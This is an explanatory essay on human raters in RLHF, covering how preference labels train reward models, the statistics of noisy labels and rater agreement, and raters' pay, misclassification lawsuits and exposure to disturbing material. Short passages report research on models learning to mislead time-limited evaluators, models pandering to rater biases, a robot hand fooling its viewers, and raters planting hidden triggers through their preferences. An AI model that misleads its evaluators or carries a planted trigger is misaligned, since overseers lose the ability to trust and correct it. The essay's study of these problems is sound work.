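# Human raters in RLHF: as workers and as a supervision signal

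## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare or score the model's answers. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Most raters are paid, usually through an outside firm. Some researchers study them as workers, with wages, deadlines and injuries, while others study them as a supervision signal, the source of a model's information about good and bad behaviour.

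*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one such job at OpenAI, based on leaked documents. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a prompt from a real ChatGPT user, summarizes what the user wanted, then rates and critiques a set of answers. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of the same reporting, adds that the contractor scores four answers from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and has to justify the choice in writing. One worker in North America earned more than $50 an hour for this work.

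Other rating jobs have a time limit for each task. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian article in which a rater who worked on Google's Gemini says her limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on a leading lab's project recalls that the client sharply cut the time for each task and that tasks that ran over were unpaid.

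For the engineers who train the model, a task like this is a few rows of data. Suppose the four answers score 6, 5, 3 and 2. Four answers form six pairs, so the task yields six preference labels, each consisting of a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater liked less. The labels don't record the timer, the hourly rate or whether the rater knew the subject. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) models the process as y = f(H, x, ε), where the feedback y depends on a human H, an example x and random noise ε. H is a person whose wishes fit some fixed scoring rule. A rater's bad afternoon can only enter through ε, but if bad afternoons push many raters the same way, the effect isn't random. The paper acknowledges that the framework departs from reality in several ways.

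### From demonstrations to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the whole procedure used to produce InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. InstructGPT is small and old by current standards.

Training started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text. Contractors first wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, including those kept from earlier users.

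Next came comparison. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, and the rankings trained the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between that number and a rater's choice is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y. The sigmoid function σ turns any number z into a probability by the rule σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50%.

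If the reward model scores answer y at 1.5 and answer y′ at 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers y is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the rater picked y and 1.31 if the rater picked y′. A choice of y widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a choice of y′ narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 pick y, these corrections cancel and the gap stays at 1, whether the other 27 misread the answers, ran out of time or held a different view.

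The formula uses only differences in score and gives each answer one score for all raters, so it cannot represent two groups of raters with opposite tastes. The labels are also not fully independent, because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, all from one person at one sitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, memorising its examples and doing worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

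The last step is reinforcement learning, which in InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to score higher. The model under training goes by the name of "policy", and its objective is to maximise

E{ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) }

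E stands for the average over prompts x and over the answers y that the policy writes. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the starting model, the one that had learned from demonstrations. The logarithm grows as the policy comes to favour an answer more than the starting model did, and β sets the price of that drift. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as before pays a penalty of 0.23. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a guess fitted to answers that raters saw. Without a brake, training can find odd answers that score well and that no rater would have liked. (InstructGPT's full objective also had a term for predicting ordinary text, which repaired losses on standard language tests.)

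The choice of β also affects how well the model's answers reflect the preferences of a minority of raters. In the objective's exact solution, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1. If β is 1, the optimal policy gives them in a ratio of 73 to 27, the same split as the raters' choices. If β is 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty still pushes the model toward giving the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

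Training with human feedback had a large effect in InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. People who had supplied no training labels showed this preference at about the same rate, although they came from the same vendors as those who had.

Some newer methods need fewer steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains on the preference labels directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Some developers also let a model do part of the rating. When people supply the labels, someone still has to decide who rates, what instructions they get, how to check their work and how to combine judgements that differ. These choices can change the data considerably. In December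 2024, new guidance stopped raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic from skipping prompts outside their expertise and told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

### Four jobs that resemble each other

The word "rater" covers several kinds of work, and people often do more than one of them.

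| Work | What the person does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ranking | Orders or scores several answers to one prompt | Preference labels |
| Safety labelling | Marks whether a text contains violence, harmful advice and so on | Yes-or-no labels for training, filters or tests |
| Red-teaming | Writes prompts meant to make the model misbehave | Examples of failure |
| Content moderation | Checks posts or chats on a live service against its rules | Decisions to remove, restrict or escalate |

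Findings about one of these rows do not necessarily apply to the others. Moderators may spend whole shifts on the worst material that users post, so their rate of psychological injury is not a good estimate of the rate among people who rank answers about tax law. Reliability also differs by task, so high agreement on which of two summaries reads better does not show that raters can judge harm reliably. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained sexual content or denigrated a protected class.

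Still, these kinds of work overlap in practice. The InstructGPT contractors gave the same answers both those safety labels and a quality score from 1 to 7. Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's review of chats in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, but its guide requires raters to escalate tasks with possible safety concerns, which means they come across such tasks.

Some ratings may never enter training. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google told the Guardian that the work of its "quality raters" helps measure its systems and does not "directly impact our algorithms or models". Many of the raters, however, understand their job as training Gemini. If Google is right, a rushed judgement distorts a measurement and affects the model only through what engineers do with that measurement. The 15-minute timer is therefore weaker evidence about training data than about the raters'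 job.

### Where raters come from

A developer can recruit its own raters, which was still manageable in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

Larger efforts rely more heavily on vendors. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) distinguishes two types. Outsourcing firms, such as Sama, which supplied Meta from offices in Nairobi, employ workers and sell a service. Task platforms, such as Scale AI's Outlier, sign people up as independent contractors and pay them by the task. Arends also cites SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, at least 30 of which serve Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

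AI labs can hire raters through other companies. Punto Informatico reports that for Project Lily, an agency called Crossing Hurdles finds the workers, Mercor pays them and OpenAI uses the ratings. According to an internal document that Cox obtained for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them only review other contractors' work. Google does not publish its numbers, but an estimate in The Nation (2025) put them at up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting companies. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Yale researcher Julián Posada, who describes firms that once bought simple image labels in low-wage countries and now recruit doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to rank answers and check results.

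Researchers have a harder time finding out how a label came about when they are further removed from the raters. Forty contractors in a chat room with the researchers can complain that an instruction makes no sense, but a complaint that has to pass through a reviewer, a paymaster and a project manager may not reach them.

### Two research communities

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, have examined how human ratings can go wrong. Casper and colleagues note that raters have limited time, attention and care, and that paying them per example gives them a reason to cut corners. They also list mistakes that many raters share, selection of raters who agree with the researchers, and deliberate sabotage. The remedies they propose are mostly technical.

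Research on labour, and much of the work around FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, focuses on the workers. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, covers low wages, waiting for work, unpaid training, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and a lack of mental-health protection. Time pressure is a source of error in the ratings as well as a harm to workers. Other FAccT work examines the purpose of the ratings. Coyne's paper distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence and raters who have some authority to decide.

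Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate these two groups' wider fields are. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them by 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers with keywords from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the other 9.5% counted as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between members of the same group, more than random relabelling of the authors would produce.

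Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51% were mixed, yet the published percentages (83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors, 68.2% for ethics authors) fit each other exactly if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. The count therefore seems either to omit the mixed authors or to assign them to a side, so it cannot show that four-fifths of collaborations involve nobody who works in both fields. The network distances suggest a weaker divide. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% under random labels, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field and within-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

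There is a divide, then, but it is less sharp than the headline number suggests. The study did not look at research on raters separately, but its keyword lists include "human feedback" as a safety term and "labor rights" and "content moderation" as ethics terms. A paper on the labour rights of people who give human feedback would therefore fall in the mixed 9.5%.

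## Raters as a noisy source of supervision

Most alignment research treats a rating as a measurement, because it gives evidence of how good an answer is, which nobody can observe directly. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) expresses this with Bayes' rule. The probability of a candidate reward model given the ratings is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that people with the preferences it represents would have given those ratings. Calculating that last factor requires a theory of how people choose. According to the standard theory, raters make many mistakes, but the mistakes do little harm under the right conditions.

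### The noisily rational rater

The theory describes a rater researchers call noisily rational, who has stable preferences and picks the better answer more often as the gap in quality grows. Such a rater chooses at random between two equally good answers and almost never picks a terrible answer over a good one. Researchers usually express this with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a useful approximation that often works well.

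*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the current method, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, averaging three to five seconds per choice. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough to teach most of the tasks. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows. The researchers thought this slightly underestimated raters' mistakes, because people who click through hundreds of clips make some at any gap. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that a choice was purely random.

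### What random errors cost

Let p be the share of labels that would favour answer y over y′ if nobody slipped, and suppose that accidents flip a share e of all labels at random. A label in favour of y is then either a choice of y that survived or a choice of y′ that flipped. Adding the two gives the observed share q:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Christiano's model assumes that 10% of choices are random, which corresponds to an e of 0.05 because half of random choices are correct.

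As long as the error rate e is below one half, the observed share q rises with p, the share among careful labels, and q is above 50% exactly when p is. The answer that careful raters would prefer therefore still gets most of the labels. At a score gap of 1, for example, 73% of careful labels favour the better answer. If 20% of all labels are flipped, the observed share falls to 64%, and a reward model would fit a gap of 0.57. Larger gaps shrink more, since even a unanimous preference now shows up as 80%. But the order of the scores is unchanged, and training mostly depends on that order. With the penalty β at 0.1, a gap of 0.57 still makes the trained model favour the better answer by about 300 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 without the flips.

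Noise makes labels less informative. At a flip rate of e, the margin by which q differs from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the number of labels needed to detect it grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2e)². A flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many labels as perfect raters would, a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many, and a rate of 45% requires 100 times as many. A developer can afford the extra labels at a 20% flip rate, but probably not at 45%.

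Experiments show a similar curve. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), raising noise by ten percentage points lowered the win rate (the share of comparisons that the trained model wins) by less than ten points when noise was below 30%. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm only when the labels were completely random. The three types of noise tested did about equal damage at equal rates.

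In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) start from the same formula and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They write it as q = p + (1 − 2p)e, where e is the share of labels flipped, so the observed preference q differs from the true preference p by 2e·|p − ½|. A model trained with DPO learns the distorted probability, so they call DPO "not noise-tolerant". DPO also gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model's current scores, and many flipped labels are among them. Flipped labels are hard to find and remove. If 30% of labels are flipped and the true preference is 60%, the model has to be within 4 percentage points of its final probabilities before its losses reliably separate good labels from flipped ones. Their proposed method lost at most 4% in win rate with 40% of labels flipped.

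Random flips in raters' labels don't change which of two answers ranks higher, but they make people's preference look weaker than it is. This weakening matters little for a chatbot that only has to give the better answer, but it matters more for a model that should reflect how divided people are.

Later work mostly refines e. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes one known flip rate for the whole dataset and tunes it in practice. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each item its own rate, ignores the label when that rate is one half and trains on the opposite label when it is higher. This can correct raters' mistakes, but a poor estimate of the rate can also overrule correct labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also tests flips that depend on features of the item. In its simulation with 10% random flips, reweighting the labels cut the relative error of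 the estimate from 0.36 with ordinary DPO to 0.22. All the methods in that comparison needed validation data with error-free labels for tuning.

A developer can also pay several people to rate the same item and take the majority vote. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Exactly three are right 31% of the time (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²), exactly four 36%, and all five 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With eleven such raters, it would be right 92% of the time. But if the raters all rely on the same misleading web page, the vote is no better than one rater's judgment.

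### How often raters agree

Preference tasks have no answer key, so the early RLHF papers reported how often people agreed. Casper and colleagues put agreement at 63% to 77% across three projects. One is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which OpenAI trained models on comparisons of summaries. The others are InstructGPT and an Anthropic chat assistant, both from 2022.

The last column below gives an accuracy calculated from the agreement rate. If two people are each right with probability a, independently of each other, they agree on a two-way choice with probability a² + (1 − a)². Solving for a gives the accuracy, assuming that there is a right answer and that both people are equally good at finding it.

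| Project | Pair | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Two raters | 72% | 83% |
| OpenAI summaries | Two researchers | 73% | 84% |
| OpenAI summaries | Rater and researcher | 77% | 87% |
| InstructGPT | Two raters who supplied training labels | 73% | 84% |
| InstructGPT | Two raters who supplied none | 77% | 87% |
| Anthropic assistant | Rater and researcher | 63% | 75% |

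On these assumptions, between 13% and 25% of labels were wrong. Noise at these rates does fairly little harm. The estimates are old, and the tasks differ too much to rank the companies by them. Anthropic's raters judged open-ended conversations by their own idea of helpfulness, and the company had not selected them for agreement. Liang and colleagues cite noise levels of 20% to 40% for later datasets, from both human and AI raters, and noise near 40% would do much more harm.

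The summarisation project also tested majority voting, and found that using three labels per comparison instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters made independent errors at the implied accuracy, agreement would have risen to 78%. The result therefore appears to support the theory, although researchers can also be wrong, and a mistake they share with the raters counts as agreement.

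In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and compared their answers with labels from high-quality raters. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right roughly 90% of the time. On some sentences, most of the people checking were evidently wrong, and adding more votes does not correct those errors.

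High agreement also doesn't prove that raters are doing good work. The InstructGPT raters who agreed most had not taken the screening test. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed 65% to 80% of the time depending on difficulty, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparison. One researcher may have pointed out things the other had missed, or one may have given in to the other.

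*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that dropping the raters who agreed least did not help the reward model, and that including even low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that reward models trained on a mix of high-agreement and low-agreement examples led to better results later in training. If such labels are flipped less than half the time, each still carries some information, which would explain part of this. Another part of the explanation may be that people disagree for good reasons.

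### Problems that more labels do not solve

Casper and colleagues surveyed ways human feedback departs from the simple model. They call a problem tractable if developers could fix it within RLHF, and fundamental if fixing it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They say the distinction is soft, but it separates errors caused by running a project badly from errors that remain even when it is run well.

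The paper begins with misaligned evaluators, who pursue something other than the developer's goal. Raters have biases, and a model can learn to pander to them. A malicious rater could also plant a hidden trigger in the model by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. It is unclear how feasible this is, although similar attacks on other kinds of fine-tuning have worked with very few examples. The paper classes all these problems as tractable, because developers can select and check raters more carefully.

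The next group of problems comes from the difficulty of oversight. Errors from haste, inattention or missing information count as tractable here. The paper's example of missing information is a simulated robot hand that people trained by watching flat images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked the same on the screen. More raters would not have caught this, because they would all have seen the same image. The fundamental problems in this group are that people cannot judge very hard tasks well and that a model can mislead them.

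A separate group of problems concerns data quality, which is limited by cost. Long conversations take longer to rate, so a fixed budget covers fewer of them, and the trained model tends to be worse at them. The last group concerns the form of the feedback. Comparisons, for example, don't show how much better one answer is. Casper and colleagues imagine answers of type A, which raters always value at 1, and answers of type B, which raters value at 10 when they notice the merit and at 0 when they overlook it. If raters notice it 40% of the time, B is worth 4 on average but loses 60% of comparisons with A. If five independent raters decide by majority vote, B loses 68% of the time.

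### Work that raters cannot check

"Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising models well with limited time and people, including models whose work is too hard for people to check. The difficulty remains even when raters are careful. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022), cited by Casper and colleagues, evaluators with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

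In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell made an early case for studying human judgement directly. They argued that if people's judgements define what a model should do, the success of alignment depends on how people reason, which machine-learning researchers are not trained to investigate. They were particularly interested in debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. They suggested testing it with human debaters rather than waiting for AI systems that could debate well enough.

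In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people with limited time judge a model's answers to reading and programming questions. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved its wrong answers more often. This is a serious problem for the flipped-label formula, which treats e as a fixed property of the raters. Training favours answers that score well, and a wrong answer that fools raters scores as well as a correct one. The flip rate can therefore rise during training on the answers the model learns to give, and the errors are all in the model's favour.

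The experiment does not show how much of this was due to the evaluators' ability, because their time was limited. With more time, they might have caught some of the wrong answers, though Saunders's unlimited-time result suggests they would still have missed others.

### Helping raters with AI

One response is to give raters an AI assistant. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than the typical rater. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

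The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the assistant's output for the hard sentences. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with only the search results and quoted evidence. No other version improved accuracy significantly. Raters who saw both the reasoning and the verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. A debate-style version, which argued for each verdict, didn't help, possibly because raters ignored it. Using the votes of raters who saw the evidence to judge the hard sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

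The benefit disappeared in a later round with the same pool of people. Unassisted raters were now right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. The task was checking facts in single sentences, so the results may not apply to choosing between two long answers. Still, an assistant tested on beginners can evidently make more practised raters less accurate.

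An AI assistant can also make raters' scores more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a scientific paper and then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to prove much, but the researchers raise the possibility that the critique anchored the scores. If so, the higher agreement would be a bad sign, because any mistake in the critique would affect all four scores.

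People checking an AI's suggestions may also let errors pass because each correction is extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency to do this. People with a more favourable view of AI left more mistakes uncorrected, and bonuses for the top performers made no meaningful difference.

### What this research measures

These studies record agreement, accuracy, confidence, the number of labels per item and sometimes the time per item. Developers and vendors also track individual raters. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the vendor Scale mixed examples with known answers into the raters' normal work and used the results to estimate how far it could trust each rater.

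Wages, contracts, working hours and exposure to disturbing material are mostly missing from research that treats raters as a noisy source of supervision. Casper and colleagues list what a company should disclose about its human feedback: how it selected and trained its evaluators, how it chose the examples, what type of feedback it used and how it checked quality and consistency. Pay and hours are not on the list. They object to low pay for data workers in Kenya, but in a separate passage on social and economic equity.

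Some papers do report how raters were paid. A footnote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* mentions that raters earned an hourly wage, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes its pay scheme in full. People who correct AI-written video captions get base pay, plus a bonus that they lose if a reviewer has to fix their work. Reviewers earn a bonus for each mistake they fix and pay a penalty if they were wrong. Neither paper reports comparing different pay schemes on the same task, so neither can show how pay affects the error rate.

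Alignment researchers have a good reply to the complaint that they ignore working conditions. If raters approve wrong answers because they cannot spot the mistakes, better jobs will not solve the problem. A permanent contract does not help a rater follow a proof that is too hard for them. Higher pay could attract raters with more expertise, but they too have limits, and models keep improving. On this argument, bad jobs mostly cause the tractable errors, which developers can already reduce with more labels and better checks, and research should focus on the fundamental ones.

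The reply is convincing for work that no available rater could check in any reasonable time. It is weaker for the large amount of work that raters can check, because their ability depends partly on the conditions of the job. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* names the initial training of its annotators as its largest single cost, and a project loses that investment when trained people leave. Raters in the fact-checking study improved from 75.1% to 82.7% without any new assistant. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, though better raters may also have been more likely to return. Spending more time on each task may also have helped. People completed 25.2 ratings an hour in the first round, or one every 2.4 minutes. In the later round they averaged 13.0 an hour, or one every 4.6 minutes, although that average includes groups with an assistant to read. The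 study cannot separate the effect of practice from that of time per task, and an employer has a good deal of control over both.

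## Raters as workers: pay, psychological harm and invisibility

Evidence about raters' working lives comes mostly from interviews, job adverts, employment contracts and lawsuits. None gives a reliable average, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter or join a lawsuit, and adverts show the most that someone could earn. More of the evidence concerns content moderation and safety labelling than ranking.

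### Pay by country and task

For *Ausbeutung im Tech-Sektor*, an investigation by the German newspaper taz, reporters contacted more than 200 gig workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 at length. Nearly all of them had helped train AI models. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* presents the investigation in English. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* summarises Rest of World magazine's reporting on the rates that Outlier, Scale AI's task platform, advertises. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) recovered the employment papers of four people who moderated content for the outsourcing firms Teleperformance and Sama.

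| Work | Country | Pay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts and rating answers on Outlier | United Kingdom | About €14.30 an hour, training unpaid | One worker, taz |
| Comparing two answers on Outlier | India | $20 to $30 for about 15 hours, never paid out | One worker, AlgorithmWatch |
| Training AI in Tagalog on Outlier | Philippines | Up to $7.50 an hour | Advertised rate, Cook |
| Training AI in Swahili on Outlier | Tanzania | Up to $12.50 an hour | Advertised rate, Cook |
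| Training AI as a physician on Outlier | United States | Up to $180 an hour | Advertised rate, Cook |
| Moderating content at Teleperformance | Kenya | From 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month | Employment papers, Tighanimine and colleagues |
| Moderating content at Sama | Kenya and Nigeria | 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month, including an allowance | Employment papers, Tighanimine and colleagues |

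Teleperformance's contracts require 45 to 48 hours a week, so $230 a month comes to about $1.20 an hour. Sama pays roughly twice that. Bonuses can raise pay by up to 20% at either company, but they depend on targets that the contracts don't specify.

Ranking answers can pay just as badly. The rater in India compared answers from two models for about five hours a day over three days. The full payment of $20 to $30 would have come to between $1.30 and $2 an hour. The rater says Outlier instead suspended the account for breaching its policy and paid nothing. The company replied to AlgorithmWatch's accusations of wage theft but would not answer the specific questions.

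The gap between $7.50 and $180 is harder to interpret because it mixes the effects of country and expertise. Cook describes the Filipino and American jobs as the same work, but one of the tasks for Outlier's recruits is to develop complex heart cases, which needs medical training. Inc.'s *'It's a Scam.' Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI's Subsidiary* provides a fairer comparison. It describes messages from recruiters offering a journalist in New York $21, $40 and $25 an hour at different times, at least once for teaching AI models how to write. Those offers are about three to five times the top rate for Tagalog. In a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, Scale says its rates reflect skills, project details and location, and that contributors know the rate before they accept a task.

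An hourly rate doesn't account for unpaid time. John, a doctoral student in Brighton whom taz interviewed, started on Outlier at a few cents above the British minimum wage. In three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which lowers his average to about €10.70 an hour. More than once he trained for a project that never started. He earned less than his normal rate for overtime. Many other interviewees in Europe and the United States told the reporters they were not paid for training, meetings or conversations with managers.

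Outlier's terms also let it hold payments while it investigates a task. If it decides that someone broke the rules, it can keep "some or all amounts accrued", and it can close an account without notice. Cook reports that Scale's older platform, Remotasks, had the same provisions in 2021. The terms don't show how often Outlier withholds money, but under them a rater can finish the work without knowing whether they will be paid.

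### Misclassification lawsuits

California law entitles employees, but not independent contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime pay, and meal and rest breaks. If the raters whom platforms sign up as contractors are legally employees, the vendor has misclassified them and may owe them back pay.

California decides such cases with the "ABC test", which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. According to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, the company must show that the worker is free from its control, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade in the same kind of work. The second requirement is hard to meet for a company that sells labelled data, because labelling data is its business.

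Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale in December 2024. He alleged that Outlier had promised him $25 an hour but paid only a fraction of it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025). He also said the company removed workers from its Slack channels when they questioned their pay. The tasks in his complaint included evaluating a model's responses, labelling data and creating content, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). As evidence of control, McKinney cited pay cuts when a task ran past Scale's time estimate, transfers to lower-paid projects without notice, and software that took periodic screenshots.

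Scale disputed the claims but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement after mediation before a retired judge. The San Francisco Superior Court has given it preliminary approval, but Cook still describes it as proposed. The settlement covers everyone who worked as a Scale contributor while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026, whatever tasks they did. King & Siegel put the number affected in the thousands. If it were 10,000, the fund would average $1,250 per person before lawyers' fees.

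King & Siegel, which represents workers in such cases, argues that the size of the payment reflects how hard it is for companies like Scale to pass the ABC test. That may be right, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Scale denies liability, and the settlement does not resolve whether its raters were employees.

Other vendors face similar claims. McKinney's lawyers sued Surge AI in May 2025 on behalf of Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II, who had worked to improve chatbot responses. He alleged that Surge made annotators train without pay and set nearly impossible time limits that reduced their earnings. Surge did not respond to the Los Angeles Times. *AI Taskers and Trainers*, an account of both cases by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, lists rating and comparing answers among these workers' tasks. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse,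 2026) reports another suit in July 2026 over thousands of college students and others who trained AI models. Professionals have brought a similar case against Mercor.

Becoming an employee may not end the problem. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* describes Chloe Agape, who worked for Scale as a contractor, then as an hourly employee and finally on a salary, and says she did similar work throughout. Her complaint alleges that Scale's software counted time at the computer but missed meetings and phone calls, and that she got no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee.

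She filed the suit on May 9, 2025, the day the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale that had been under way since at least August 2024. A Scale spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that the company works hard to pay contributors fairly and would "vigorously defend" itself against inaccurate claims.

### Harm from disturbing material

The best-known case of psychological harm comes from safety labelling. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama to label text describing sexual abuse, violence and self-harm. Sama's workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their work helped train a filter for toxic text and did not involve ranking ChatGPT's answers. All four workers who spoke to TIME said the job had mentally scarred them. Some said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the figure at 70 and said that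 workers could see counsellors. OpenAI said it took the mental health of its contractors' employees seriously and had understood that workers could refuse such work without a penalty.

In January 2025, contractors in the United States made similar claims against Scale AI in a suit over tasks closer to red-teaming. According to King & Siegel, Outlier workers had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reports that contractors had to look through "depraved images" and that some reported post-traumatic stress disorder. Writing such a prompt may harm workers differently from reading one, because they have to imagine the abuse in enough detail to describe it.

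Raters do not always know what a task contains before they open it. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) begins with a composite case based on documented risks. A worker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages to a suicide crisis line. After finishing it, the worker writes to the designer that the task brought back symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and that they would have avoided it if it had carried a warning.

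Researchers interviewed 23 people in universities and companies who design crowdwork tasks such as labelling violent content, moderating disturbing text and red-teaming. The designers had no shared standard for warning workers. They relied on their own sense of what would upset people and described the risk in very different ways. They often learned of harm only from indirect signs after the work was over. Prolific asks designers whether a task contains disturbing material and gives them a place to describe it, while Amazon Mechanical Turk offers less guidance.

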